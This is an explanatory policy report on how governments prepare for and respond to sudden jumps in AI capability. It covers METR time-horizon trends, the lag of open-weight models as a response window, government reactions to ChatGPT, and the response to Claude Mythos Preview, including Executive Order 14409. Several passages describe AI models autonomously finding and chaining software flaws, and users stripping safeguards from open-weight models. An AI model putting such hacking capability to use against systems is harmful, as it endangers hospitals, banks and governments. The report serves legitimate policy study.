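# Government contingency planning for sudden leaps in AI capability

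## What is a sudden leap in AI capability, and what would a government have to do about it?

Government contingency planning for sudden leaps in AI capability means deciding in advance how a state would respond if AI systems became far more capable within weeks or months. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and sell. Governments have faced such leaps at least twice. The first came when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the second came with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at breaking into computer systems prompted international warnings in April 2026.

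In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described the task as predicting, detecting or preventing time-sensitive emergencies involving AI. They drew their approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for events without knowing what form they will take or when they will happen.

### Capability jumps and AI incidents

A capability jump is a large rise, over weeks or months, in what the best AI systems can do, beyond what officials had planned for. The definition refers to plans because there is no good way to measure the size of the rise itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so one more point on a test need not mean the same amount of improvement each time, and "a big leap" has no fixed size. But officials can check whether a new model has disproved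 an assumption in their plans, such as that no AI system could break into a company's network unaided.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both became publicly known in April 2026, are a clear example of a sudden leap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, counted them among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. The jump was measured in tests and did not depend on an attack having taken place.

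An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. One example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face used another company's model to help defend itself. The victim of an incident will usually notice and complain, but a capability jump may have no victim for months, so a government that waits for reports of harm can miss it.

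### How jumps arise, and who sees them first

The most familiar cause of a sudden leap is a new training run, in which a company trains a larger model or a better successor to an old one. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the software tasks the model could complete had grown from about five hours of human work to about twelve. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reported these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, seven weeks after publishing forecasts for the year. Cotra already thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

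A new training method can also cause a jump. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gain.

A model's capability can rise without any change to the model if the user spends more on running it. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a larger token budget lets a model try again more times after failing. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. A government that tested the model only on the smaller budget would have understated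 the length of task it could handle by a factor of more than three.

Testers may also discover a skill that the developer did not expect, because a skill can go unnoticed until someone tries the right set-up. METR's evaluators begin by trying different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and by fixing failures caused by the set-up rather than by the model's lack of ability.

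Companies are well placed to see all of this first, since they run the training, own the computers and test the models before anyone else. Outsiders see what the companies choose to show them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the conclusions but omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

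A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that judgment on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

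### Six steps of a response

Whatever the cause of a jump, a government's response consists of six steps.

1. Learn. Officials find out that a jump has happened, whether from the company, from their own tests, from intelligence or from the news.
2. Assess. Technical staff establish what the model can do, how reliably, and who could get hold of it.
3. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so judges whether routine measures are enough and, if they are not, chooses others.
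4. Act. Agencies carry out the decision, for example by warning hospitals and power companies or by asking or ordering a developer to delay a release.
5. Inform the public. The government tells people what it knows and what they should do, while holding back details that would help an attacker.
6. Stand down. The government lifts the special measures once defences have caught up, or once the assessment turns out to be wrong.

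In practice the steps overlap. A ministry may want to warn hospitals before its testers finish, and it will have to comment publicly as soon as the news leaks.

Four planning terms recur in this field. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a planned response. A playbook is a written plan for who does what, and in which order, once a trigger occurs. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers rehearse by talking through an invented crisis. Surge capacity is the staff and equipment that a government can add within days or weeks. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended triggers, written plans and regular drills to the US government. They noted that the country's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

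### Why weeks matter

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

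A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; the model usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers, who know less about the job than the people who normally do it.

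When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, horizons were doubling about every seven months. By January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days (4.3 months). METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

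A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the newer pace held, a law that took eighteen months to pass would come into force when models could handle tasks 32 times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of systematic error would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

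A tenfold rise in the length of task an AI system can complete may be a large or small gain in capability, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for a model. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. An official cannot tell from a steep slope on a time-horizon chart alone that something dangerous has happened.

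### The response window

A more practical measure is the time between a company discovering a new skill in its model and the release of the first open-weight model with the same skill. Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers that make it work, are public. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders.

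Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary by skill and date. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months on METR's tasks. In the newest estimate, dated 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

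Hacking skills have taken longer to spread. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of that newer range in October.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, a company finds a new hacking skill in an unreleased model and releases the model an assumed eight weeks later. The lags are the estimates above.

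| Day | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's testers discover the skill | Start of the clock |
| 56 | The company releases the model | Assumption |
| 149 | An open-weight model could match its general ability | 93 days after release (Raschka) |
| 178 to 269 | An open-weight model matches its hacking skill | Four to seven months after release (UK AISI) |

A government that heard on day 0 would have between 25 and 38 weeks before the skill became available to everyone. One that heard at release would have 17 to 30 weeks, and one that took a further two months to notice would have 9 to 22. Part of that time would go to assessment, since a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and part to the slow work of repairing software in hospitals, banks and ministries.

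A real case fits the illustration fairly well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Neither model got through the institute's hardest simulated network.

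An October 2026 test reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also shows what the end of a window looks like. Security fixes for the Firefox browser become public before users receive them, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

A government's window to respond could close early if a foreign actor stole a model's weights or users found a way around the safeguards of a model already on sale, two of the three emergencies that Wasil and colleagues worked through. Frontier models would also keep improving. At the pace METR measured in November, their time horizons would grow two- to fourfold in the months that an open-weight developer needs to catch up, so a government may still be dealing with one jump when the next arrives.

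### Are jumps sudden at all?

Many people who follow AI closely doubt that its capability will leap suddenly. They think capability rises fairly steadily and spreads slowly through the economy, because organisations need years to rebuild their work around a new tool. If they are right, regulators, standards bodies and security agencies would have time to adjust in the usual way, and a special emergency system would mostly produce false alarms.

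The record supports this view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having considered very fast progress in 2025 a serious possibility. By August, companies had run several training efforts much bigger than GPT-4's, and progress had been somewhat faster than before, but there had been no very large jump. Cotra's January median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. That looked far too low by March, but METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to it, though measured on a different set of tasks.

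*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the charts by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about twelve minutes. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

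METR's update includes similar evidence about work that calls for judgment. Models tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests otherwise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. It is unclear whether this acceleration will lead to further acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will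 hold research back, but thinks such a shortage could still slow research later and calls a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

The dispute matters less for contingency planning than it first appears, because a smooth rise in skill can produce an abrupt change in what an attacker can achieve. For example, an attacker needs to complete 32 steps to take over one of UK AISI's simulated networks. If we assume, for simplicity, that a model must get every step right and has the same chance at each, then raising that chance from 90 to 98 per cent raises its chance of taking the whole network from about 3 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times) to about 52 per cent.

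Slow adoption is a good reason to expect that AI's effects on jobs will arrive over years and that ordinary policy can handle them. It gives little protection against hacking, because one group with a downloaded model and a few thousand dollars can attack without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Much of the defence against hacking is also ordinary policy, such as better basic security in every hospital and ministry, and a government that had already done that work would have fewer emergencies to plan for.

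## How quickly did governments respond to ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, to collect feedback from a varied group of users. By its own account, recorded in a Rome court judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the company did not expect the chatbot to become so popular. Governments did not expect it either, and none restricted the service until four months later.

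The surprise was partly about how people used ChatGPT rather than what it could do, since it was similar to models that OpenAI was already selling to software developers. It still counts as a capability jump because it disproved an assumption in officials' plans. The European Union's draft AI law, for example, assumed that an AI system has a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, but ChatGPT had none.

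In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee that advised the British government, sent officials a memo on foundation models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. The memo stressed the need for rapid government action, according to the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). Ministers promised a taskforce about three months later.

### The timeline

The table counts days from ChatGPT's release, with 30 November 2022 as day 0.

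| Day | Date | Act | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 13 March 2023 | Britain promises a taskforce on foundation models | Statement |
| 120 | 30 March | Italy's data-protection authority restricts ChatGPT | Binding order to one company |
| 132 | 11 April | China publishes draft measures on generative AI | Draft rules |
| 145 | 24 April | Britain gives its taskforce £100 million | Funding |
| 155 | 4 May | The White House meets four chief executives | Statement |
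| 233 | 21 July | Seven companies make commitments to the White House | Voluntary deal |
| 258 | 15 August | China's final measures take effect | Rules in force |
| 334 | 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding order to US agencies |
| 336 | 1 November | The AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in England | Statement |
| 373 | 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Political agreement |

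Which government responded fastest depends on what counts as a response. Britain was the first to make a promise, Italy the first to impose a binding order on a company, and China the first to have general rules for generative AI in force. The United States held a meeting early but was slower to create legal duties. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers, a deadline that fell 424 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU was last on almost any measure. Its AI Act entered into force on day 610, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on day 976, in August 2025.

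### Italy's order

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The authority treated the bug as a leak of personal data, and ten days after the bug its president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante was responding to this incident, which happened 110 days after the jump in capability that came with ChatGPT's release.

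The authority could move this fast because it needed no new law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already let national authorities limit a company's use of personal data. The Garante's rules let its president act alone in urgent cases, and the full panel ratified the order on 8 April. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time, so Italy did not have to wait for another country's regulator to lead. The company responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

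OpenAI's managers met the panel by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the authority set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The company had to meet seven of them by 30 April for the restriction to be lifted. Among other things, it had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, offer a way to correct or erase false information about them, and ask users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for checking ages and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

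Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with bringing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check to ChatGPT within weeks. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so the court held that Italy should have handed the case over. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the court ruled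 only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### China's measures

China had a head start because its regulators were already working on AI-generated content. They had worried about face-swap videos since before 2020, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024), and rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier Chinese term for generative AI, took effect in January 2023. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* adds that these and an earlier set of rules had created an algorithm registry, which became central to how China governs AI.

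The draft of 11 April relied heavily on rules already in place. Article 6 of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), required companies to submit a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a service to the public. Both procedures came from existing regulations, and most of the penalties came from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

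The draft mainly concerned what chatbots could say. Their output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and could not call for the overthrow of the socialist system. It also had to be true and accurate, which no chatbot of the time could guarantee. If a service produced forbidden content, its provider had three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence.

The regulator took comments until May and issued the final measures with six other government bodies on 10 July. They came into force on 15 August and were China's first binding regulation on generative AI, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. TAG Alliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023) found the final text softer and friendlier to business than the draft. For example, the final text asked companies to take effective measures to improve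 accuracy, whereas the draft had required content to be true.

Italy and China responded quickly because each had a regulator that could use its existing powers. The drawback was that each regulator focused on the problem its powers covered, which was personal data in Italy and online content in China. Neither set out to learn whether the technology could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon.

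### Britain's taskforce

The UK Government promised an AI taskforce in the March 2023 update of its security and foreign policy strategy, citing the launch of ChatGPT and saying it wanted the country to be at the forefront of the technology. The government's April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, mentioned safety but allocated the money to infrastructure for foundation models and to buying AI for public services. The government modelled the taskforce on its Covid-19 vaccine taskforce and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

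The taskforce's purpose soon changed. In June, UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced the investor as chair and put safety research first. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose tests of Mythos Preview are described above. Ministers had set it up largely to help Britain compete, but it became the country's main source of knowledge about dangerous capabilities. The change worked because the taskforce had money, access to the prime minister and a loosely defined job, so its leaders could change direction without a new law.

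### The American meeting, commitments and order

Vice President Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House on 4 May. Very little came of the meeting directly. According to the White House (2023), the two sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration.

The July commitments were more specific. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with governments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets no deadlines or penalties and contains no promise to tell the government promptly when a model is much more capable than expected, which is what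 officials would most need in a sudden leap. Eight more companies joined in September, when the administration described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action".

Executive Order 14110 came closer to filling that gap. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible security risks. The authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. As the Federal Register (2023) sets out, companies would have to report on:

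- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold lets officials hear about a large training run before it finishes, but it would miss a jump in capability that came from a better training method or from using more computation to run an existing model.

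The order also gave agencies a long list of tasks. By July 2024, they reported finishing all those due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

### Bletchley and the rewriting of the AI Act

At the Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not legally binding.

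When ChatGPT appeared, the EU was already well advanced on a binding law, but the law did not fit the new technology. The AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and placed the heaviest duties on risky ones, such as systems for scoring exams or selecting job applicants. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) observed that ChatGPT caught the drafters off guard, since a general-purpose system can do both harmless and very harmful things. If the law regulates uses, much of the burden falls on companies that build products on such a model, although they may know little about how it works.

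Six days after ChatGPT's release, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that mostly left the details for general-purpose AI to later rules. The European Parliament added specific duties for foundation models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, partly out of concern for European developers. The December compromise required all developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, among other duties. Developers of the most capable models would also have to test them, reduce their risks and report incidents.

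So the year of delay came mostly from reopening a law that was nearly ready. A government with no draft would have had less to undo, but it would also have had no negotiators or legislative timetable already in place.

### What was left by 2026

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The voluntary commitments that the previous administration had collected never became law.

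Italy's restriction ended in 2023, and its fine was overturned in 2026. China's Interim Measures appear to still be in force, despite their name. The AI Act is law. A later section covers the powers it gives the EU over developers, along with other legal powers that governments could use quickly. Britain's taskforce is now UK AISI.

Italy's order was the fastest binding act, but little of it remains beyond the changes OpenAI made to its product, while the slowest act on the list became a statute that no single leader can cancel. A temporary order may be acceptable in an emergency, since it only has to last until something better replaces it, but no Italian or European measure on dangerous capabilities was ready to follow the order of March 2023.

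### Was it right to go slowly?

Governments arguably lost little by taking their time. Italy issued its order because of a data leak, which ordinary privacy law could handle, and no government declared an emergency over ChatGPT. Delay also improved the rules. China dropped demands that companies could not have met, and an EU law passed in 2022 would have barely covered the models that mattered most a year later.

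Governments were still building the means to examine the technology, so their slowness did not reflect a finding that it was fairly harmless. In April 2023 Britain's taskforce had no chair. The US Energy Department was told to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks from AI only that October, and its 270-day deadline fell 604 days after ChatGPT's release. The harms turned out to be small, but officials had little way of knowing that in advance. Writing permanent rules slowly was defensible, but taking until 2024 to prepare basic tests was much harder to justify, since testing a model does not commit a government to any policy.

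The same pace would be dangerous after a jump in AI hacking skill. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that defenders have four to seven months before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. Italy issued its order on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. By the end of the seventh month, China had also issued draft rules, Britain had announced a budget and the White House had held a meeting, none of which would have helped a hospital secure its computers. Officials might well have moved faster if ChatGPT had been good at hacking, but only after discovering that ability.

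## How did governments respond to Claude Mythos?

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to anyone outside the government, Anthropic told US officials that the model was good at hacking. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in response 56 days later, after calling off an earlier signing about three hours before it was due to take place.

### What the model could do, and who could use it

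Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking skill came from its ability to write and reason about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

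Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By 2 June these first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The 10,000 figure counts all the flaws found, whether or not they had been repaired.

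US intelligence agencies also tested the model. Capacity, citing the Associated Press, reports that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, though the AP's source cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit them that quickly.

### The first weeks

The table counts days from Anthropic's announcement, with 7 April 2026 as day 0.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
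| About −7 | Around 31 March | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent call technology chief executives |
| 0 | 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs |
| 10 | 17 April | The White House chief of staff meets Anthropic's chief executive |
| 28 | 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers |
| 44 | 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of the order |
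| 56 | 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 64 | 10 June | The US cyber defence agency tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first |
| 98 | 14 July | The White House launches a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 116 | 1 August | Deadline for the framework on early access to models |
| 119 | 4 August | The White House goes through the framework with companies |

It is unclear when officials first heard about Claude Mythos. According to the online news site NCT, Axios reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. That account is second-hand, but the Miami Herald also reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before the limited release.

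On a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, Vance and Bessent asked how safe the companies' models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed light regulation of AI, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes his change in tone to a White House briefing on Mythos.

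On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, summoned bank chief executives to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). Many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for an industry meeting, which helped. On 27 April the Treasury brought together banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators at a roundtable, part of an existing series (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)).

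Smaller operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water companies, usually turn to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, for help. Anthropic had briefed CISA on Claude Mythos, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency could not use the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was already using it, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff over the previous year or so, but it is unclear whether that explains the delay.

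Relations with Anthropic were also difficult. The Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and at the White House meeting on 17 April both sides tried to keep that dispute separate from the company's other dealings with the government, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). CISA gained access only in June, and Defense One (2026) found that it had no clear guidance on how to use the model. By early July the agency was using the model to scan government code for flaws, three people told Reuters (*US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The first companies had begun about three months earlier.

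CAISI moved faster, announcing agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI (Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026)).

Outside the United States, Britain could evaluate the model itself because UK AISI had staff and tests ready. The Bank of England and the Bank of Canada also held meetings about Mythos in those weeks, Bloomberg Government reports. Other allies depended on Anthropic or Washington for access. In May a technology industry source asked whether a long period of exclusive American access would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The question was still open in August, when the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White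 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### The cancelled signing

By mid-May the White House had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Its most disputed part would have let developers give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 90 days before other partners received it. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by two law professors (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

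David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly raised a fear, common in parts of the industry, that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and slow American companies while China caught up. Trump gave a similar reason in public. Semafor reported that the callers found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff.

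The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system. Some of Trump's supporters wanted to go much further. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised order in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, compared it with the draft and found two notable differences. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the new text added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight, since the text was otherwise almost the same.

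The cut had a practical rationale. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. If each spent 90 days with the government, testers would have about six to evaluate at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit. A thorough evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so 30 days allows time for testing but leaves only two or three weeks to prepare defences before anyone else gets the model.

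### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. Section 1 sets out the policy of working with AI companies and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation".

Section 2 deals with cyber defence, and nearly all its tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July. The officials responsible for military and intelligence systems had to prioritise protecting them. CISA had to issue directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, small banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a joint body with industry that would find and check software flaws, avoid duplicate searches and coordinate repairs. The budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools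 that detect flaws. A sixth task, to hire more cybersecurity specialists, had a 60-day deadline.

Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days (until 1 August) to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it. A model that was good only at designing pathogens or speeding up AI research would not qualify.

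Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, although news reports often count them back from public release. The public might therefore wait longer.

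The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used such powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export rules, as described in the next section of this report.

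The order sets a threshold but includes no emergency plan for when a model crosses it. The model's developer may offer early access, but no agency has to warn hospitals, add staff or brief the president.

### Which deadlines the government met

CISA acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal civilian agencies must follow, on 10 June, eight days after the signing (CISA, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, agencies now rank each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies fix the most dangerous flaws first and may put off the rest. The directive replaced two older ones, so CISA had probably started on it before Trump signed. It does not bind hospitals or power companies, which CISA could only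 encourage to do the same.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, but said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws (White House, 2026). Frontier models, including Mythos, help to find them. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes a new platform that collects AI-generated reports of flaws, removes overlaps and identifies the urgent ones. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University where the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them have worked together since 2020. Having VINCE already in place probably helped the government to build the process in six weeks.

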